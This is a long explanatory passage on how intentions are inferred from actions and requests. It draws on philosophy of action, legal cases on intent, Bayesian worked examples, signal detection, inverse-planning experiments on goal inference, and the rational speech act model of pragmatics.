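# How well intentions can be inferred from actions and requests, and where the inference fails

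## What does it mean to infer an intention, and what counts as getting it right?

Inferring an intention means using what a person does or says to work out what they are trying to bring about. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Juries do it formally when they decide whether a killing was murder, and AI systems now do a version of it when they decide whether to answer a request. Psychologists and computer scientists build models of the process, while philosophers and lawyers have argued for much longer about what an intention is.

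An action or a request usually fits several intentions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, or she may be moving erratically towards the place she was heading for all along. Similarly, customers with different intentions could use the same words to ask a locksmith how to open a front door without the key. Most have locked themselves out, a few are curious or writing a crime novel, and occasionally one is planning a burglary.

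### Intention, goal, motive and side effect

A single act has many true descriptions, and a person acts intentionally under only some of them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe based her account of action on this point in *Intention* (1957). In one of her examples, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints for students, a man is sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his own father.

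Anscombe finds the descriptions that matter by asking "Why?". A man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he wants to refill the house's tank. Each answer describes the same act more broadly and gives the intention behind the narrower description. If we ask why he is tapping out a rhythm with the pump handle and he replies that he didn't know he was, then he wasn't doing that intentionally. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* notes that people who describe what someone is doing will usually list that person's intentional actions. In everyday speech, they do this without asking "Why?". For example, "She's running for the bus" sounds like an observation, but it includes an inference about her intention.

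An intention is what a person is trying to bring about by an act or a request. The goal is the end state at which the plan stops. Baker and colleagues treat it in its simplest form as a particular state of the world that the person wants to reach. Intention also covers the steps toward the goal. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. Although his goal was exposure, the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means.

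The motive is the further reason for wanting the thing. In the House of Lords case *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge distinguished motive from intention with the example of a man who boards a plane at London airport knowing that it is bound for Manchester. He intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be and his only motive is to escape his pursuers. Some motives aren't about a future result. Anscombe mentions revenge, which is a response to a past injury, and friendship, which puts the act in a certain light. The burglar among the locksmith's customers intends to get into someone else's house, and the motive could be money or a grudge.

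Foreseen side effects cause the most trouble. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for them in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been certain to produce that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been coming anyway. But he would still have wanted the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed without it, so he did not intend to destroy the car. An onlooker can rarely apply the test directly, because it depends on what Bob would have done in a situation that never arose.

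The same paper deals with mixed reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good to her friends and likes the tax deduction, and she would have kept the money if she had got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, so an observer who has to name a single intention will leave out the other two.

Lawyers disagree about whether a person intends the side effects they foresee. Under the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute*, a person intends a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and on that wording Bob did intend to destroy the car. Lord Bridge held in Moloney that foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. One argument for his view, given in *Legal Conceptions of Intention*, is that a surgeon may know that an operation will very probably kill the patient, yet it would be absurd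 to say that the surgeon intends the death. Ashton takes an opposing example from the Law Commission, in which someone blows up an aircraft for the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. Few people would accept "I only wanted the money" as a defence. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in England it can be enough for murder.

Much of that dispute is about blame. The narrower sense, which leaves out side effects, is more useful for predicting behaviour. Bob, for example, will take trouble to make sure that the insurer pays, but not to make sure that the car burns.

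### Weighing one purpose against another

The trial judge in Moloney told the jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look inside. They had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for combining evidence of that kind. For two possible intentions, A and B, and some evidence E, it reads:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

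The first bracket is the prior odds, or how common A is compared with B before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under A than under B. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, the odds after considering the evidence.

In the locksmith example, suppose that out of 1,010 customers who ask how to open a door without the key, 10 plan a burglary and 1,000 do not, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. One customer also asks whether it can be done without leaving marks. Suppose that 40% of the burglars would ask this, and 2% of the other customers, who may be worried about the paintwork. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 2, or 20. The posterior odds are therefore 20 to 100, or 1 to 5, so the probability that this customer is a burglar is one in six, or about 17%.

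Counting people gives the same answer. Four of the 10 burglars and 20 of the 1,000 others ask about marks, so 4 of the 24 people who ask are burglars. The question is strong evidence that a customer is a burglar, but the customer is still probably honest. If one customer in ten were a burglar, the same question would raise the probability to about 69%.

Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. If the customer then shows a driving licence with the right address, and honest customers are five times as likely as burglars to do that, the odds that the customer is a burglar fall from 1:5 to 1:25. This step assumes that, within each group, people who ask about marks are as likely to have such a licence as people who don't. A burglar who prepares a cover story breaks this assumption, because the reassuring details then arrive together. Evidence that is equally probable under both intentions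 has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however vivid it is.

In practice, the difficulty is finding the likelihoods. Inverse planning, the leading account of how people read actions, takes each likelihood to be the probability of the movements if the person were planning sensibly for that goal. The rule also assigns probability only to purposes the observer has thought of, so it can't explain why the woman turned round if the observer hasn't thought of the letter box.

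### Three standards of correctness

An observer can follow the rule faithfully and still be wrong about the person. Researchers check the observer's judgment against three quite different standards: what other people judge, what the actor reports, and what the actor goes on to do. They use the word "accurate" for agreement with any of the three.

Baker and colleagues use the first, asking how closely a model's inferences match those of people who watch animated figures move through mazes. This is a sensible way to test a theory of how people think, but it can't show that the people are right, because the figures have no real goals. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds in mental state*, make the same complaint about most psychological tests of mind-reading, which ask about invented characters. They write that an "accurate" answer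 in such tests is just a typical one.

Some AI researchers still check inferred intentions against observers' judgments. *SERUM* (2026) describes a system that labels what people in videos are doing and what they intend. The researchers checked its labels against the majority view of five colleagues who study human workflow. The check did not involve the people in the videos.

Agreement of this sort doesn't show whether an inference meets the other two standards. Suppose nine out of ten passers-by think the running woman has left her oven on, when she has actually spotted an old friend. A model that gives the oven a probability of 90% matches the passers-by exactly but is wrong about the woman. Zaki (2011) observed that research on how people infer what others think has been largely separate from a smaller body of work on how often those inferences are right.

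Scoring guesses against the actor's own report avoids the problem of invented characters. Long and colleagues filmed mock job interviews and asked both people privately, halfway through and at the end, what they were thinking, such as how well they thought the candidate was doing. Viewers then guessed those answers. *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* similarly scores guesses about another person's opinions against the answers that person gave.

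But people lie about what they intend, and honest people can be confused or forgetful. Moloney is an example. He was a soldier on leave who shot his stepfather after a drunken argument over which of them was faster with a shotgun. He was convicted of murder, but the Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. He gave several accounts of the shooting. He told the police operator that he had just murdered his father. A constable later wrote down from memory that Moloney had called it "kill or be killed", words Moloney could not remember saying. In his signed statement he said that he hadn't aimed and had just pulled the trigger, and in court he called it a lark. Because these accounts differ, anyone checking a guess about his intention against his own report would first have to decide which report to use.

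Anscombe questioned whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. In her example, a man knowingly pumps poisoned water to a household, and he might say that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes a similar case, a man who pumps for pay, and concludes that he poisons the household intentionally although he did not intend the harm. If so, even a truthful report of his aim does not settle everything he did on purpose.

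Later conduct seems a more solid standard, and it matters most to anyone who has to act on the guess, as the locksmith does. But someone still has to interpret the conduct, so this standard also depends partly on other people's judgment. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a paper on simulating users in conversation, a model predicts a user's next intent without seeing the user's next message. Human experts label the intent of the message the user actually sent, and the paper scores the prediction against their label. It doesn't treat every mismatch as a mistake, since several next intents may have been plausible.

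Conduct can also mislead about intention when people fail to do what they meant to do. Someone who means to cross the road may be hit by a car halfway, and someone who means to take the shortest way home may take a wrong turn. People also change their minds. In an example of Anscombe's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. The detective's list correctly records the margarine, but anyone who used it to infer what the man meant to buy would be wrong.

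Judging intentions by outcomes can also lead to the opposite error. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted this result but did not intend to bring it about in this way, so a judge who looked only at the outcome would wrongly conclude that he ran his uncle over on purpose.

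### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to suspect

Many practical judgments of intention are yes-or-no. If the locksmith suspects every customer who asks about marks, and nobody else, then with the numbers above, the 1,010 customers fall into four groups.

| | Customer plans a burglary | Customer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Locksmith suspects | Hit: 4 | False alarm: 20 |
| Locksmith does not suspect | Miss: 6 | Correct rejection: 980 |

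Filling in the columns requires a standard for deciding what each customer intended. If the standard is later conduct, a customer who planned a burglary and then lost his nerve goes in the right-hand column, and the locksmith's correct suspicion counts as a false alarm.

The share of correct answers is a poor summary of such a table. This locksmith is right about 984 customers out of 1,010, or 97%. A colleague who never suspected anybody would miss every burglar but still be right about 1,000 customers, or 99%.

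Two other quantities, discriminability and the criterion, are more informative. Discriminability, written d′, is how well a judge separates the two kinds of customer, regardless of how readily the judge says yes. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the judge needs before saying yes. A locksmith usually goes by a general impression more than by one question. In the usual model, the strength of this impression is assumed to follow a bell curve in each group, with the same width for both. Discriminability is then the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A locksmith who catches 40% of the burglars and wrongly suspects 2% of the other customers has a d′ of about 1.8.

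Suppose the same locksmith grows nervous after a break-in on the street and starts to suspect people on weaker impressions. With d′ still at 1.8, catching 8 of the 10 burglars means wrongly suspecting about 170 honest customers, up from 20. The locksmith's criterion has shifted, but the locksmith is no better at telling burglars from people who have lost their keys. Catching 8 burglars while keeping the false alarms at 20 would require a d′ of about 2.9, and so better evidence or more skill at interpreting it.

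## How do people work out a goal from watching someone act?

Someone who sees the woman in the street stop, turn and run can infer her goal only from her movements. Inverse planning does this by finding the goal that would make those movements a sensible plan.

### Expecting others to act sensibly

This only works if people usually act sensibly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built that assumption into his intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent that pursues its desires based on its beliefs. If a man wants coffee and thinks there is some in the kitchen, we expect him to go to the kitchen. Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as the same principle in reverse. We see the man walk to the kitchen and infer that he wants coffee.

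Infants seem to share this expectation before they can talk. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) tested it in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* using habituation, a method in which researchers show an infant the same scene until the infant loses interest, then change something and time how long the infant looks. In the best-known films, a small circle keeps approaching a large one by jumping over an obstacle between them. When the researchers remove the obstacle, infants look longer if the small circle still jumps than if it goes straight across, even though they have already seen it jump many times. Psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the circle to take the shorter path once the obstacle was gone. Later studies found the same expectation at nine months.

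Infants may work out goals without thinking about minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) opens with two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." The first mentions only a result, while the second mentions a desire. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think infants begin with explanations like the first, which need only the action, the goal and the surroundings, and add beliefs and desires later. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) defends the view that infants reason about goals, whereas other theorists have proposed that they rely on cues in how an object moves.

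In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned the infants' expectation into a computer model. The model reproduced the pattern of several infant findings and matched adults' numerical predictions. The three researchers published a fuller version in 2009.

### Running a planner backwards

The 2009 model starts with a planner, a program that finds the route to a goal with the lowest total penalty from every square of a map. The planner then scores each possible move by adding the move's own penalty to that of the best route from where the move ends. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a step up, down or sideways has a penalty of 1, as does standing still, and a diagonal step has a penalty of about 1.4. Standing still is penalized because a person with a goal should want to reach it without delay.

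People don't always make the best move, so the model gives each move a probability that falls as its cost rises. The formula is the softmax rule:

P(move given goal) = exp(−β × cost of move) / [sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available moves]

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the agent is assumed to choose the best move. When β is zero, all moves are equally likely. When β is large, the agent takes the lowest-cost move almost every time. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the costs, so a value of β means little unless the units of cost are also given.

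Bayes' rule then turns the planner round:

P(goal given moves) ∝ P(moves given goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The model calculates the right-hand side for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. For a path of many moves, the first term on the right is the product of the probabilities of each move. This is the rule from the locksmith example, except that the planner calculates the likelihoods, so nobody has to guess figures such as how often burglars ask about marks.

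Suppose someone is going to either A or B, and there is a wall with a gap in it on the way. If they are going to A, going round the wall takes the same effort as going through the gap. If they are going to B, going round takes 2 more units of effort. To keep the sums short, we treat the route as a single choice. The person goes round the wall.

Someone going to A would go round half the time, whatever the value of β. Someone going to B, for whom that way is longer, would go round with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2β)), which is 0.12 when β is 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.12, or about 4.2, and with equal priors the probability of A is 0.81. If β is 0.25, someone going to B would go round 38% of the time, and the probability of A is only 0.57. The map and the movement are the same in both cases, so the probabilities differ only because the onlooker trusts the person less to take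 the better route when β is lower.

In this example, a detour is stronger evidence of the person's goal than a short cut. If the person goes through the gap instead, the probability of B is 0.64 when β is 1, and it can't exceed two-thirds for any β, because half the people going to A would also use the gap.

### Aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues compared the model with people in three experiments. In the first, which used 99 short animations, 16 participants watched what they were told were intelligent aliens moving through mazes. Each maze had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

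The researchers tried three versions of inverse planning. In the simplest, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, it can change its goal along the way, and in the third, it can have a subgoal, a place it means to visit first. They also tried a simple heuristic that assumes the alien is probably going wherever its last movement pointed. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

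| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-movement heuristic does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment and isn't far behind in the second. Most of the time an alien is moving toward its goal, so its last step suggests the same goal as its whole path. The best model's correlation of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that people think about plans, since a rule that ignores plans reaches 0.96.

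The trials where the two accounts disagree provide better evidence. In some of the mazes with a gap, the alien went round the wall and then took a step that suited A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien going to B could have used the gap. The heuristic predicted almost equal ratings. When the alien then turned clearly towards B, participants rated B more likely, as the changing-goal model predicted, whereas the fixed-goal model still predicted a higher rating for A.

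The third experiment distinguished the accounts more clearly. In it, 23 participants watched the same alien reach a marked goal up to four times, usually from different starting points, and then predicted its route from somewhere new. A person who strays from the route home once may just have wandered, but if she passes the same corner whether she is coming from the office or the doctor's, she is probably stopping at a shop there. Participants likewise predicted another detour if the earlier paths had bent towards the same spot for no visible reason, but not if the alien had only been getting past an obstacle. They were more confident when the detours were longer or more numerous. The subgoal model captures this pattern because an extra stop explains a crooked path better but has a lower prior probability, so the model favours one only when the detour is unlikely to be chance. The changing-goal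 model and the heuristic treat each detour as a change of mind, and they predicted the participants' answers poorly even after the researchers adapted them to the task.

One limit of these experiments is that the researchers chose β to fit the participants' ratings. The best value for the changing-goal model was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have contributed to this difference, because they told the second group that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". If so, β partly measures what the onlooker has heard about the agent.

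The researchers also supplied the candidate goals, which aren't marked in everyday life. In the first two experiments, participants and models only had to choose between three letters on a screen, and participants had already been told that the moving dots were intelligent beings. In the third experiment, the subgoals could be anywhere on the grid, but the final goal was still marked.

### Wanting something that isn't there

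The 2009 model also assumes that the agent can see the whole maze, so it can't represent mistaken beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption, using a story about food trucks. A campus has two parking spots and three trucks that might use them (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). A hungry student comes out of his office and sees the Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

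People who watch this say that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have had no reason to walk on, and if he had preferred Lebanese food to Korean, he would have stayed when he found the Lebanese truck.

In the model, desires and beliefs explain the path together:

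P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation given actions) ∝ P(actions given new beliefs and desires) × P(new beliefs given percepts and old beliefs) × P(percepts given situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

Percepts are what the student can see from where he stands. From right to left, the terms in the formula cover what he might want and believe at the outset, what he would see, how that would change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to walk as he did. The first term after the ∝ is the same softmax planner as before, but it now uses the student's beliefs, which may be false.

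Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 versions of the story. The model's results correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model. When the student could not have false beliefs, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. When walking carried no penalty, they were 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs.

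A rival model used only motion cues, such as whether the student was moving towards a truck. Its correlation with people's judgments about the student's beliefs was 0.77, as good as the full model's, but its correlation for desires was only 0.62. Even on beliefs the match was rather crude, because most of the rival's predictions fell into two clusters and hardly varied within them. In a second experiment, 176 participants knew which food carts a person preferred and had to work out where the carts were from the way the person searched. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the motion-cue model.

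The researchers generated 78 stories but analysed only 73, leaving out five that did not fit a rational agent. The results therefore don't show how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense under any combination of beliefs and desires.

### How much someone wants it

Knowing that a person is going to the Mexican truck doesn't tell us how far they would walk for it. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from a young age, think of themselves and others as weighing rewards against costs. On this account, an onlooker assumes that a person chooses whatever gives the largest difference between the two:

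utility = reward − cost

An onlooker learns more about what people want when they go to some trouble to get it. Suppose an apple is one step away, a banana is five steps away, and each step takes one unit of effort. A woman who fetches the banana must value it at least 4 units more than the apple. A woman who takes the apple might like apples better, but she might also like the two fruits equally or prefer bananas by up to 4 units, so the onlooker learns much less about her tastes from her easy choice.

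The calculus also lets an onlooker consider that the same action can be harder for one person than for another. A boy who leaves a toy on a high shelf may not want it, or he may be bad at climbing. Seeing him climb for something else would help to decide between the two. Tests with adults suggest that people judge costs and rewards together, and that a model with both fits their judgments better than one that infers only goals. More watching does not always remove the ambiguity, and there are proofs that some of it can remain however much behaviour the onlooker sees.

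### Goals that nobody has listed

A model that needs a list of goals can't explain where the list comes from. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an onlooker guesses the word. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks. An onlooker would need a lot of effort to work out a plan for every possible word at every step.

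The model first generates guesses about the person's goal, then checks them against the person's actions. Suppose a stack of blocks reads "nk" and someone puts an "i" on top. An English speaker will think of "pink", and the model generates the same guess from statistics about which letters tend to follow one another. If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", the letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but someone spelling that word probably wouldn't cover the "p" they needed. The model uses inverse planning to take this into account and lowers the weight of "pink", which then tends to drop out as new guesses are added. It keeps only a few guesses at a time, and the version that kept two matched people most closely.

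The researchers tested the guess-and-check model against 100 participants, each of whom played 8 of 16 rounds. They measured how far each model's guesses overlapped with the participants', on a scale where 1 means identical. The guess-and-check model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for planning for every possible word and between 0.30 and 0.32 for guessing without checking. These differences are small, and all the scores are below 0.44, the overlap between one half of the participants and the other.

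The rounds with misleading clues are more informative. In some, a likely-looking word no longer made sense as a plan, as in the "pink" example, and both the participants and the guess-and-check model were considerably more accurate than guessing alone. In others, the first few letters suggested the wrong word, and participants held on to it too long. In one of these, they still gave a lot of weight to "atom" and "custom" after the misleading opening moves. An onlooker who considered every word from the start would have avoided this error, but one who keeps only a couple of guesses may miss the right word.

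Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 175 of the 800 sets of answers, which may make the model look better than it is. They excluded these because the participants had never changed their guesses, or had only added new ones and never removed any. The researchers thought these participants hadn't followed the instructions, but they could also have been guessing without checking, which is one of the things the experiment was meant to detect.

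### Reaching, helping and sharing

For *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning* (2021), Qian, Kryven and colleagues filmed two people picking up one of 18 objects from a table, and blurred their faces so that participants couldn't follow their gaze. Participants watched the first part of each film and clicked on the object they thought the actor was reaching for. For an easy object in the middle of the table, they were right about half the time after seeing half the movement, when chance would be one in 18. When a transparent barrier stood on the table, they almost never identified one of the harder objects behind it.

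The inverse planning model in this study contains a simulated skeleton. It computes how a body with those joints would reach for each object with the least effort, without toppling over or hitting anything, and compares the result with the actual path of the wrist. Much simpler models either picked the object nearest the hand or extended the wrist's path as a straight line or a curve. The skeleton model predicted participants' guesses slightly better than these did when the hand was still far from the table. The simple models improved as the hand closed in, since a hand just above a cup is easy to interpret without a model of the body.

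Some goals can't be marked on a map at all, because they concern another person. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, define helping as acting to increase someone else's expected reward, and hindering as acting to reduce it:

helper's reward = ρ × (other person's expected reward) − cost of the helper's action

When ρ is positive the agent is helping, and when it is negative the agent is hindering. This definition covers actions that look very different, such as pushing someone towards a flower, moving a boulder out of their path or stepping aside to let them by. Twenty adults watched a large and a small figure in a maze and judged the large one's goal. Inverse planning had a correlation of 0.83 with their judgments. A model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures, had a correlation of 0.77, even though it was fitted directly to those judgments. The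 cue model was weakest on helping and hindering, where similar movements can serve opposite goals.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add the relationship between two people to the costs of what they do. In one of their stories, two people at a food truck could share a burrito by biting from it in turn, or go and find a knife to cut it. Finding a knife takes effort. Biting from the same burrito is uncomfortable for colleagues but not for a couple. The model adds the two costs together:

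cost = effort + discomfort, where discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how far the act exposes the two people to each other, and intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest. The exponent γ sets how quickly closeness removes the discomfort. If two colleagues bite from the same burrito, they must have wanted it badly or had no knife nearby. If we don't know who the two people are, the shared burrito suggests that they are close, but less strongly if they were starving.

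Six experiments with 1,554 participants supported this. The model's predictions correlated with people's average changes of mind at about 0.99, close to the maximum possible given the variation between participants. A standard inverse planning model without relationships gave almost the same results for colleagues as for couples. The full model also did well on stories about sharing a bed or comparing salaries. However, these correlations compare averages over many stories and people, which smooths out most differences between individuals.

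### Do onlookers really plan?

This is a lot of computation for something people do at a glance, so they may use simpler methods. One candidate, which keeps appearing as a rival explanation in these experiments, is to rely on cues, such as assuming that people want what they are moving towards. Another is to use a script, a stored outline of how a familiar event goes, which AI researchers proposed in the 1970s. For example, an observer who knows how restaurant meals go can tell that someone who catches the waiter's eye and scribbles in the air wants the bill, without reasoning through the person's possible plans.

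Baker and colleagues responded to the point about scripts in 2009. They argued that a method based on past behaviour needs many examples to predict how people with a certain goal will act. Assuming that people act efficiently allows a prediction even in situations the onlooker has never seen, such as an alien ignoring a gap in a wall. This shows why inverse planning would be useful, but the 2009 experiments didn't compare it with a script-based model. They also used unfamiliar situations, where a script wouldn't help. Much of daily life is routine, and in a restaurant people may well infer goals mostly from the script.

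Cue-based models have done well in direct comparisons with inverse planning. They nearly tied with it in the first maze experiment, tied with it on the student's beliefs, and caught up with it late in a reaching movement. But when the two disagree, people's judgments tend to match inverse planning, as they did when the alien went round the wall. The cue models also needed new weights for each experiment, and in the second food-cart experiment they fitted worse than inverse planning even with 48 weights.

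*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) studied how people use their inferences, which is harder to explain by cues. Participants played a treasure hunt for money. They could search for an amulet themselves or pay a little to watch another player who knew where it was. On one map they watched for 2.9 steps on average, by which time the other player had turned towards the right place. When the researchers added two more places to the same map, participants watched for 7 steps. A model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the cost of watching closely matched both figures. Models that always watched to the end, or didn't infer the other player's goal, matched people's behaviour poorly. People watched slightly longer than the best model predicted, perhaps to make sure that the last step hadn't been a mistake.

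The more modest reply to the objection is that people plan, but only over a few possibilities. The Block Words model has to plan for only a couple of words at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that if checking a guess takes enough effort, it is better to guess without checking. Chen and colleagues similarly had a language model suggest what else the two people at the food truck could have done, and ran the planning calculation on that short list. They don't claim that people come up with alternatives this way.

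The 2017 paper makes a narrower claim, about which conclusions people reach from which evidence, and leaves open how the brain reaches them. Someone with enough practice might learn a shortcut that gives the same answers as a planner in familiar settings, and the ratings would look the same. The ratings would also look the same whether onlookers have a theory of how other people plan or imagine what they would do themselves. In 2009, Baker and colleagues suggested testing the second possibility by recording how onlookers plan their own routes and checking whether this predicts how they interpret someone else's.

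## How do people work out what a speaker wants from what they say?

Asking for something is also an action, so a listener can interpret a request much as an onlooker interprets a walk to the kitchen. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) opens with the philosopher Paul Grice's remark that he wanted to treat talking as a kind of rational behaviour. On Grice's account, listeners assume that the speaker is cooperating and infer what a cooperative person would have meant by those words.

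### Passing the fish and the salt

Grice expected cooperative speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and called these expectations maxims. A listener who relies on them can understand more than the words say. In an example from *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021), a guest asks you to pass the fish when there are two fish dishes on the table. You pick up the dish nearer to you, because the guest could have reached the other one without your help.

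Sometimes the words don't state the request. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about the listener's abilities, and "Yes" would be a complete answer. In the 1970s, the philosopher John Searle set out how a listener could work out an indirect request like this one. The speaker almost certainly knows that the listener can pass the salt, so she must have another reason for asking. Her question is about something the listener needs to be able to do to give her the salt, and people at dinner often want salt, so she is probably asking for it.

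Searle also saw that convention plays a part. "Do you have the ability to pass the salt?" literally means the same as "Can you pass the salt?", but hardly anyone would say it to get the salt. A listener may therefore recognise "Can you pass the salt?" as a familiar formula and skip reasoning about what the speaker wants, just as a waiter can follow the script for the end of a meal.

### The rational speech act model

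Grice's account explains how a listener could reach a conclusion but not how confident the listener should be. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) quantified that confidence with the rational speech act (RSA) model. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the same ideas to language models, still calls RSA the most prominent formal account in its field.

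The model starts with a literal listener, who knows what words mean but doesn't think about the speaker:

P_literal(meaning given words) ∝ P(meaning) × [1 if the words are true of that meaning, 0 if not]

The speaker chooses words by considering what this literal listener would make of them:

P_speaker(words given meaning) ∝ exp(β × [log P_literal(meaning given words) − cost of words])

Words are useful to her if they would make the literal listener confident of the right meaning, and less useful if they take effort to say. This is the softmax rule from inverse planning, and β is again the rationality parameter, although linguists usually write it as α. Finally, the pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to reason about the speaker:

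P_pragmatic(meaning given words) ∝ P_speaker(words given meaning) × P(meaning)

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives an example in which a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind. She may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and she says "blue".

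The literal listener rules out the green square and gives each of the two blue objects a probability of one half. If he had heard "circle", he would have been certain that the speaker meant the blue circle.

The speaker's choices are simplest to calculate when β is 1, every word has zero cost and the literal listener starts out thinking each object equally likely. The exponential and the logarithm then cancel, so the speaker uses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would pick the right object on hearing it. For the blue circle, that probability is 1 for "circle" and one half for "blue", so she is twice as likely to say "circle". For the blue square, it is one half for both "blue" and "square", so she is equally likely to say either. The table shows her choices for all three objects.

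| Object in mind | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener compares the entries in the "blue" column. If he had no reason to expect one object more than another, the odds of the square against the circle are 1/2 to 1/3, or 3 to 2, so he gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. He favors the square because the speaker would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle.

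This is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It would be stronger if the listener expected the speaker to choose her words more carefully, which a higher β represents. The probability of the blue square rises to 0.89 when β is 4, and returns to one half when β is zero, because the speaker then picks any true word at random.

### A correlation of 0.99

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, who were split into three groups and each saw one set of three objects. The speaker group bet on which word they would use for an object, and the listener group heard a word and bet on which object it meant. The third group was told only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object it meant. This group's bets measured salience, which is how much an object attracts attention before anyone describes it, and the researchers used them as the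 prior. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99.

Sikos and colleagues looked at where that figure came from. In about a third of the original items, the word fitted only one object, so anyone who knew English would get it right. In about 40%, reasoning about the speaker couldn't show which object was meant. Only about 17% were like the blue square, where such reasoning points to one object. Leaving out the predictions of 0% and 100% reduces the correlation to 0.87, which is still high, but Frank and Goodman hadn't compared their model with a literal listener who uses the same priors.

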